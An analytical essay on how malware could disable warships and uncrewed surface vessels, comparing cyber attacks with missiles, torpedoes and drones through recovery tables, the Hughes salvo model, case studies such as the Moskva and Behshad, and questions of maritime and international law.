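A civil ship can usually stay in port while its computers are checked for malware. In December 2025 French authorities arrested a crew member of the Italian ferry GNV Fantastic on suspicion of installing remote-access malware, according to TechRepublic's *Italian Ferry Malware Attack Sparks International Probe* (2025). The ferry was docked at Sète, in southern France, and returned to service after extensive security checks, which its operator said had found no operational damage. A destroyer's crew in battle would have far less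 information when deciding whether to keep using a suspect computer. They might reasonably use it for one task while keeping it away from the weapons.

### The choices open to a crewed ship and a USV

| Step | Crewed ship | USV |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | A sailor turns a switch or pulls a cable | Software or a remote operator does it, possibly over the link under attack |
| Switch to a backup | Sailors use spare computers, local controls, paper charts and their own eyes | The craft has only the backups its designers installed |
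| Enter a fallback state | The captain can keep fighting with fewer systems or withdraw | The craft follows a preset rule or waits for orders |
| Restore | The crew reloads software and replaces broken parts | The craft reloads from protected memory or waits for a technician |
| Verify | The crew compares displays with instruments off the network | A separate computer checks, or an operator relies on transmitted data |
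| Last resort | Abandoning the ship puts the crew's lives at risk | The navy can sink or abandon the craft |

Crewed ships have the advantage at almost every step because sailors can improvise. War on the Rocks argues that an uncrewed vessel's chances of surviving fall faster during a voyage than a crewed ship's, even if both have equally good equipment and suffer the same faults. Small problems add up. For example, a power interruption may mean reloading the keys that encrypt the vessel's communications, and if a key loads incorrectly, someone has to fix it remotely.

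Sailors from a nearby ship could board a disabled USV and repair it, but the ship would have to stay fairly close. War on the Rocks points out that a USV's radio signals may reveal the position of ships around it, so a commander has reason to keep the USV far away. An enemy that captures a disabled USV may be able to use it to enter the fleet's networks, so a navy that plans to abandon these craft needs a way to erase their keys or sink them.

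Symes, Blanco-Davis and colleagues (2024), in *The survivability of autonomous vessels from cyber-attacks*, reached a similar conclusion about civil craft. They reviewed 67 documents and found that automated vessels have "a low ability to recover from an attack". Research on attacks against such vessels was so scarce that the review included attacks on the whole maritime sector. This makes the finding a reasonable judgement about the technology rather than a measured recovery rate.

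Because a USV has no one aboard, its commander can restart its computers immediately or order it to continue with damaged systems. The commander can also send several craft and accept the loss of some.

That plan depends on the craft failing separately. Suppose ten USVs each have a 5 per cent chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing five or more is about 0.006 per cent. If every failure has a common cause, the chance of losing all ten is 5 per cent. The average loss is half a craft in both cases, but with a common cause a single fault can end the mission. A navy could reduce that risk by running different software on part of the group, or by updating a few craft first and the rest later.

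### Who has to follow the rules

| Rule or project | Whom it binds | What it covers | Public evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR E26 | Many civil ships contracted from 1 July 2024 | The ship as a whole | Tests before the ship enters service, then surveys |
| UR E27 | The same ships, through their equipment suppliers | Individual systems and equipment | Certificates that products comply |
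| CYBERSAFE | US Navy organisations and, through contracts, suppliers | Components critical to a ship's safety or mission | No published figures on its effect |
| RHIMES | Nobody, because it was a research project | Machinery controllers | No results in the 2015 announcement |

E26 applies to passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage and high-speed craft on international voyages, and to some offshore units. For warships it is optional guidance. Offshore Technology's description of E26 and E27 as a minimum standard for all newly built vessels is therefore too broad. MarineLink's *ClassNK Issues Guide on Cyber Resilience of Ships* (2024) explains that E27 covers the equipment aboard and has the same starting date as E26.

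A navy that adopted E26 voluntarily would still need rules of its own, because E26 lists systems such as propulsion, steering, power and navigation, but not weapons or a combat management system. Offshore Technology reports that naval programmes usually add government rules to the civil ones, and that these government rules are mostly based on security for office computers instead of machinery. In the mid-2010s the US Navy created CYBERSAFE, modelled on SUBSAFE, the safety programme it set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. CYBERSAFE applies the strictest controls to a limited set of critical components. Pentagon testers still found serious cyber weaknesses across American weapon systems in fiscal 2025.

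Before a ship enters service, E26 requires its builder to disconnect the zones, flood the networks with traffic and show that essential functions continue. These tests are better evidence than a written policy, and they address an area that the industry has neglected. *IACS UR E26 and E27 guidance*, by the security consultancy Pen Test Partners, says that maritime security has mostly concentrated on identifying and protecting systems and given very little attention to detection, response and recovery.

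Passing these tests shows that the barriers and switches work as designed on the day, but not that they would hold against a skilled intruder who had studied the ship. A product approval, such as the one NACOS Marine's navigation system received for E27 in December 2025, likewise confirms only that the product meets the standard. Ships contracted since July 2024 have had little time at sea, so it will be years before anyone can compare how they and older ships fare under real attacks.

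## Malware compared with physical attack

A crew may recover from malware within hours by reloading clean software, but that won't repair a flooded engine room. An enemy who wants to disable a warship therefore has to weigh malware against missiles, torpedoes, drones and precise strikes on a single radar or weapon. Each of these methods can achieve a mission kill but may also fail.

### Eight tests for each weapon

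The entries in this table are general judgements based on how the weapons work, not measurements. A model trojan would score much like malware, except that the attacker usually has to plant it even earlier.

| Test | Malware | Anti-ship missile | Torpedo | Drone | Strike on one radar or weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for one attack | Months to years | Minutes to hours after finding the target | Hours to days, to get within range | Hours to days | Hours, plus knowledge of where to aim |
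| Certainty of effect | Hard to predict | Depends on the target's defences | High if it hits | Low for one, higher for a group | Moderate, because the target is small |
| Duration | Minutes to weeks, longer if equipment breaks | Weeks to permanent | Often permanent | Days to permanent | Days to months |
| Confirming the damage | Difficult from outside | Often possible within a day or two | Usually clear if the ship sinks | Often on the drone's own video | A silent radar may only be switched off |
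| Reuse | Until the defender finds and fixes the flaw | Needs a new missile each time | Needs a new torpedo each time | Usually needs a new drone | Needs new ammunition |
| Cost | Copies almost free, preparation costly and secret | Often over $1 million | Often several million dollars | Thousands of dollars to over $1 million | Similar to a missile |
| Reach across a class | Possibly every ship with the same software | One ship | One ship | One ship | One part of one ship |
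| Attribution | Weeks, months or never | Usually quick | Slow if nobody saw the submarine | Often quick, from wreckage or claims | Usually quick |

A navy spends years developing a missile, but once the missile is aboard, the crew can fire it soon after finding a target. Malware requires new work for each kind of ship, and an ordinary software update can undo that work.

Physical attacks can fail too. In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two ballistic missiles at an American aircraft carrier and a destroyer. Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again* (2026) reports that, according to US Central Command, both ships evaded the attacks and nobody was hurt. After a miss, an attacker can usually see what happened and fire again. If malware does nothing, the attacker may not know whether the crew removed it, an update broke it or the conditions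 for activating it never arose.

The nearest physical equivalent of disabling malware is a strike on one part of a ship. On 8 May 2026 the US military fired precision munitions into the smokestacks of two empty Iranian tankers, according to PBS's *U.S. military hits 3 Iranian oil tankers after saying Navy ships were*. Repairing such damage requires new parts and perhaps a shipyard. Malware usually does less lasting harm, but it can also leave equipment that has to be replaced. In 2025 the group Lab Dookhtegan broke into Fanava, an Iranian satellite communications company, and used its access to attack dozens of tankers. The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Cyberattacks Doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that the group finished by ruining the ships' modems, which then had to be physically replaced.

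The Fanava case also shows malware's greatest advantage: an attacker can reach a whole fleet through one supplier. In March 2025, the hacking group Lab Dookhtegan claimed to have disrupted communications on 116 Iranian ships, by its own count, and said it had timed the operation to coincide with US attacks on the Houthis, according to TradeWinds' *Hackers claim to have disrupted communications on 116 Iranian ships* (2025).

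After the intrusion on the VL Prosperity, US officials came to suspect a much wider campaign. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) reported in November that hackers might have compromised up to 50 commercial vessels. They got in through known flaws in a common make of firewall, and in some cases moved from the ships' office computers to their operational technology. A US official said the hackers "could have impacted" propulsion, steering and navigation but gave no example of them doing so. The hackers may have reached more ships than a missile attack would, but US agencies had no current reports of operational disruption.

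Three months after boarding the first tankers, investigators were still examining whether Iran was responsible. Missile launches are usually easier to trace, though it can also be unclear who fired a torpedo. The South Korean corvette Cheonan sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation took nearly two months to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, citing recovered torpedo parts among its evidence, and North Korea denied responsibility.

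Confirming that malware has worked matters most when other forces depend on the result. Suppose a commander sends aircraft towards a destroyer because malware should have disabled its radar. If the crew has removed the malware, or has switched the radar off to make the attack look successful, the aircraft will face working defences. The attacker might be able to check through its access to the ship's systems, but only while the ship's link to the outside stays open.

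An attacker can copy malware for almost nothing, but may be able to use it only once before the defender fixes the flaw on every ship. A navy can run out of missiles, but firing one doesn't usually make the rest useless. At the start of the US war on Iran, former officials and cyber operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected American cyber forces to hold back some important capabilities for specific moments.

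No reliable public figure exists for the cost of preparing malware for a warship. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses told Military Times that open-source estimates put a Corsair at about $1.1 million, and press reports put Ukraine's Magura sea drones at roughly a quarter of that. A team of skilled programmers working for several years would cost more than either. The expense is easier to justify if the malware works against many ships than if it works only once.

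### How malware could help a missile attack

Malware doesn't have to disable a ship by itself. It could weaken the ship's defences just before missiles arrive, and a simple model gives an idea of how much that might be worth. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treated a battle between missile-armed ships as an exchange of salvoes. A salvo puts this many ships out of action:

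ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

Here A attacking ships each fire α accurate missiles, B defending ships can each stop b₃ of them, and b₁ hits put one defender out of action. Hughes uses "out of action" to mean unable to fight for the rest of the engagement, and also calls this a mission kill. Sinking the ship would take about two to four times as much ordnance.

Suppose eight accurate missiles approach three ships, each of which can stop two missiles and succumbs to two hits. The ships stop six missiles, and two get through:

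(8 − 2 × 3) / 2 = 1 ship lost

Hughes also included a factor between 0 and 1 for defenders who aren't fully alert. He had unready or inattentive crews in mind, but the same factor can represent malware that slows a radar or delays the order to fire. If malware halves the defence, the ships stop only three missiles, and five get through:

(8 − 0.5 × 2 × 3) / 2 = 2.5 ships lost

In this example, the attacker would need 11 missiles to do the same damage without malware, three more than with it. In the next table, only the size of the salvo changes.

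| Accurate missiles fired | Ships lost with a full defence | Ships lost with half the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 |

Malware matters most when the salvo is between three and 12 missiles. It makes no difference to a salvo of three, which even the weakened defence can stop, or to a salvo of 12, which overwhelms the full defence. Malware that removed one ship from the fight could do more than malware that halved the defences of all three. If the attacker then aimed all eight missiles at the other two ships, those ships would stop four, and the remaining four would put both out of action. All three ships would then be disabled, at least until the crew of the first one restored its software.

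The fractions come from Hughes's assumption that a ship loses strength in proportion to the hits it takes. If eight missiles split three, three and two, and each ship stops two, two ships take one hit each and the third is untouched. The "one ship lost" is two ships at half strength. With half the defence, each ship stops only one missile, and the hits are two, two and one, which put two ships out of action and damage the third.

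The model also simplifies battle by assuming that the ships on each side are identical, that missiles spread evenly over their targets, that both sides can find each other, and that no missile gets through until the defence has reached its limit. It gives an average without showing how much real results might vary, and they vary more when missiles share a fault or when one decoy fools several of them. The arithmetic can also cover other weapons. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* describes a salvo exchange in which the attack may include torpedoes and mines, and the defence may include jamming and decoys.

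Malware is another common cause if it affects all three ships alike. The model then gives a loss of 1 ship if the malware fails and 2.5 if it works. With a 50 per cent chance of working, the average loss is 1.75 ships, but the attacker never gets that average and may not know which of the two results to expect when firing. The figure of one half is also invented, because nobody has published a measurement of how far malware would reduce a warship's defences. Hughes warned that nobody can know a model's inputs before a battle, and called his own results "merely indicative".

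The model suggests that a defender should build tougher ships or more of them. If each ship could absorb four hits instead of two, the five missiles that got past the weakened defence would put 1.25 ships out of action instead of 2.5. Hughes found that this "staying power" is the element of ship design least affected by how a battle unfolds. Malware can't weaken a steel bulkhead, but it could stop the pumps and firefighting systems that keep damage from spreading.

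### Could cyber operations decide a battle?

Those who expect cyber operations to decide battles can cite Hughes, whose work shows how much a side gains by striking first. In an example based on the carrier battles of 1942, three aircraft carriers face two, and each carrier's aircraft can disable one enemy carrier. If the larger force strikes first, it disables both enemy carriers and loses nothing, but if the smaller force does, its two carriers face only one. Malware that blinded a fleet for an hour could therefore decide the outcome by letting the enemy strike first, even if every computer was working again by evening.

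AI strengthens this argument because an attacker who corrupted a USV fleet's shared software could weaken many defenders at once, whereas each missile can hit only one.

In 2024, retired admirals T.J. White and Danelle Barrett, with Commander Jake Bebber, warned in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* that the US Navy hadn't planned adequately for a war that combined cyber and maritime operations. Fox News' *Navy leaders say military branch is not 'adequately' prepared for a cyberwar* reports their fear of "a very bad day" at the start of a war in 2026. Their warning is informed opinion based on an imagined war, not a test result.

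American leaders have since claimed successes for cyber operations. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in March 2026 that US cyber and space forces were among the "first movers" in the strikes and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 also reportedly began with cyber operations against air defences. President Trump claimed credit for a blackout in Caracas during a US operation in Venezuela, according to Lawfare.

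All of these claims favour the side that made them. Caine gave no details and credited cyber and space operations together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from malware rather than methods such as jamming. Bombing also destroys radars and cuts communications. Iran could still fire missiles at American warships six months later. RUSI leaves open whether cyber operations are mainly useful for opening an attack or can also help sustain its physical effects.

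### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, an article from 2021, explains why cyber operations often achieve less than people expect. Enthusiasts expect them to be fast, anonymous and able to affect many targets. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker who relies on secretly exploiting someone else's system has to give up some of these advantages to get others. He uses three measures:

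- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect.
- Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the system and the effects produced through it.

Improving the speed, scale or control of a malware attack tends to make the other two worse. A navy that needs results next week has to use whatever access it already has, which may be to an email server and not the engines. To stop every destroyer of a class, it has to place code on many ships, which takes time and increases the chance that somebody finds the code or that it malfunctions. To blind one radar for ten minutes at a chosen moment, it may have to study the ship for months and test the malware on a copy of the system.

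Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including five major disruptive cyber operations. He chose this conflict because Russia was a leading cyber power facing a much weaker opponent over many years, which should have made success easier. He found that the trade-offs limited what the operations achieved. The campaign against up to 50 merchant ships looks similar, since it had wide reach but no confirmed effect on machinery. However, the hackers may not have intended to affect machinery.

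Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that this assessment ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations still face the trade-offs because they depend on secret exploitation, and that they tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. This is a serious problem in combat, where a commander may have only minutes to stop an enemy ship.

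A navy can ease the problem by doing the slow work in peacetime, since an operation that takes effect in a second may follow years of preparation. Maschmeyer was also mainly asking whether cyber operations could help a state reach its political goals without open war, which is a much larger task than helping eight missiles get past three ships. His argument is strongest against a battle plan that depends on the malware working.

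### The sinking of the Moskva

On 13 April 2022 two Ukrainian Neptune missiles hit the Russian cruiser Moskva in the Black Sea. Fire spread to the ammunition, and the ship sank the next day. The Moskva was the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet and the largest Russian warship lost in wartime since the Second World War. There is no public evidence that malware played any part.

The sinking supports the sceptics, because two missiles put the ship out of action permanently. But outsiders couldn't confirm the cause at once. Ukraine claimed the hits the same evening, while Russia reported a fire and later stormy seas. The Pentagon said on 14 April that it couldn't confirm a missile strike, and a senior US defence official confirmed one the next day.

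The Moskva's defences are better evidence for the other side of the argument. She had three layers of air defence and radars that could have given three or four minutes' warning, but there is no record that the crew used any of them. Analysts have suggested that outdated radar, tired operators and poor training may explain this.

One rough estimate based on the salvo model assumed that the Moskva could stop six Neptunes and would sink after five hits, so an attacker would need 11 missiles against an alert crew but only five if the defence did nothing. In fact, two were enough because the fire reached the ammunition. Malware aimed at air defence would be intended to cause the same lack of response. The loss of the Moskva is evidence that this effect can be valuable, but also that an enemy may achieve it without malware when a crew is unprepared.

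### Drone attacks on ships

In February 2024 Ukraine said that groups of Magura sea drones had sunk two Russian warships, the missile corvette Ivanovets and the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov. The drones filmed the attacks, which gave Ukraine evidence of its hits almost immediately, and it released the video. Ukraine could also build more of these cheap drones and attack again, even after Russia had studied the method. This weakens the case for spending years on malware to stop one small warship.

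Drones can be vulnerable to a loss of communications, though. In September 2022, a group of Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol but lost contact and washed ashore, according to Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson. The drones used SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, which was not active around Crimea. No enemy had hacked Starlink, but the incident shows how an attacker might stop a whole group of craft by attacking a link they all share.

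In autumn 2025, the US Navy sank a retired frigate, the Simpson, with air and surface drones. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) reports that all the drones came from a single ship and that command centres ashore coordinated the attack. It calls the result the beginning of an "era of drone-enabled sea control". The test can't support a claim that broad, because a retired ship has no crew to shoot back or put out fires.

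### The reported operation against the Behshad

The best-known reported cyberattack on a state's ship is from February 2024. NBC News, citing three US officials, said that the United States had attacked the Behshad, an Iranian vessel that gathered intelligence on cargo ships. The Times of Israel's *US conducted cyberattack on suspected Iranian spy ship* summarised the report, which said the aim was to hinder the ship from sharing that intelligence with the Houthis. VOA's *US Cyberattack Hit 2 Iranian Military Ships in Red Sea* cited a source who said the operation had also targeted an Iranian frigate. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Iran said the Behshad's mission was to counter piracy.

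Nobody has published evidence of what the operation did to either vessel. VOA reported that the Houthis continued their attacks on shipping. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Carried Out Covert Cyberattack on Iranian Spy Ship* reported that the attacks subsided in early February, around the time the Behshad anchored off Djibouti. A spy ship in port can't watch the shipping lanes as well, so a lull would not prove that the cyberattack worked. *Iranian Ship Back in Gulf of Aden After Reported US Cyberattack* (Longley, 2024) later found that the Behshad's return to the area coincided with new Houthi attacks.

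A physical attack on the Behshad's predecessor, the Saviz, had a clearer effect but did not end the mission. An unexplained explosion damaged the Saviz so badly that Iran had to replace it with the Behshad. The Maritime Executive dates the explosion to 2019, while other reports place it in 2021. Both cases show that disabling a ship may not stop its work, because an enemy may have another ship.

The Behshad case offers little evidence that cyber operations decide battles, but it suggests why a government might still choose one. The United States could interfere with the ship's work without sinking it or killing its crew, and officials could describe the operation as a response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers.

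### Warship immunity and the use of force

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a warship on the high seas complete immunity from the jurisdiction of any state except its own. Foreign officials may not board, search or arrest it. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, treats interference with computers aboard such a ship as a breach of its immunity. The manual isn't a treaty, so it doesn't bind governments. In an armed conflict, an enemy warship is a lawful target, and immunity doesn't protect it from malware or missiles.

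It is less clear whether a USV counts as a warship. The convention requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and lawyers disagree about whether a remote operator can meet those requirements. When China seized a US Navy underwater glider in December 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it five days later. Military Times reported in 2026 that US forces had destroyed two Iranian boats whose crews tried to take a Saildrone USV in the Strait of Hormuz. That happened during a war, so it doesn't settle the legal question, but it shows that a navy may use force to keep an uncrewed craft.

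The UN Charter's ban on force is separate from a warship's immunity. It prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The *Tallinn Manual* compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one to determine whether it counts as a use of force. Malware that wrecked a ship's engines or drove it onto rocks probably would, and malware that killed sailors almost certainly would. Deleting a day's contact reports probably would not. Malware that stopped an engine for an hour without damaging it would be harder to classify, and the answer could depend on where the ship was at the time.

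Self-defence depends on a further threshold, an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice said in 2003 that mining a single military vessel might be enough to meet it. By analogy, malware that did similar damage to a warship might also be enough. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, whereas many other states reserve that right for the gravest uses. Two governments could disagree about whether the same disabled ship justified a military response.

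The legality of the cyber operation against the Behshad depends partly on what it did to the ship. Just Security's *Key Questions in U.S. Cyber Attack on Iranian Spy Ship* treats it as quite plausible that the operation fell short of force, for instance if it only jammed transmissions or changed data. It might then have been lawful as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal step short of force that a state takes to make another state obey the law. If the operation had destroyed equipment, the United States would have needed a claim of self-defence. Just Security rejected the earlier attack on American soldiers as a basis for that claim. Houthi attacks on shipping had a stronger connection to the operation, but relying on them raised the question of whether Iran was legally responsible for them.

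### Implants found in peacetime

A navy that finds dormant malware on a destroyer in peacetime may not be able to tell what it was for. The same access can be used to steal the ship's plans or to stop its engines. International law doesn't generally prohibit espionage as such, though entering a warship's computers might breach its immunity. Malware that has done no damage is also hard to classify as a use of force. The case would be different if the navy had good evidence that the malware was about to disable the ship as part of an imminent attack.

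Discovering the malware could still worsen a crisis. The navy would have to search every ship with the same software, perhaps keeping some in port, and an opponent might mistake this activity for preparations for war. If the navy removed the malware quietly, the attacker might notice and use the remaining malware before losing that too. An ordinary software update could create the same pressure to act early that War on the Rocks expects commanders to feel with missiles.

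Malware is also a poor tool for threatening an opponent. A government can display a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it reveals how its malware would disable an enemy's ships, the enemy can fix the flaw the malware exploits. Keeping the malware secret preserves its value in war, but an opponent who doesn't know about it won't be deterred by it.

Malware can also spread beyond its target. Just Security notes that Stuxnet infected computers around the world, including at American oil refineries. A worm intended for one navy's ships could reach merchant vessels or a third country's fleet, especially if they use the same commercial equipment. Even if it did no damage, the affected countries would have reason to ask who released it.

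### When an armed vessel fires instead of stopping

An attacker who uses malware to stop a vessel may instead cause it to shoot at the wrong target. Malware that disables the engines doesn't necessarily switch off the weapons, which may have their own computers and power. A damaged recognition model could classify a fishing boat as a warship as easily as the reverse. A vessel authorized to choose targets could then attack the fishing boat and kill people before an operator intervened. There is no public case of malware causing this.

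A warship's crew can misidentify an aircraft, with terrible results, even without malware. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. On a ship with corrupted software, even an officer who checked carefully might find data that supported the mistake.

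If a corrupted vessel fired on a neutral ship and killed sailors, their country would have to decide whom to blame. The vessel's owner might blame hackers but be unwilling to reveal secret software to prove it. The hackers' government would have little reason to confess, and the evidence might have sunk with the USV. The neutral country could retaliate against the vessel's owner long before investigators found the malware, especially if it already distrusted the owner.

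The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. In a malware attack, these precautions should include working out what an armed vessel might do after its software fails. An attacker who only wants to stop a USV therefore has good reason to attack its propulsion rather than its recognition model. The vessel's owner can also reduce the danger by installing a weapons lock that works without the main computers and stays closed unless a person opens it.
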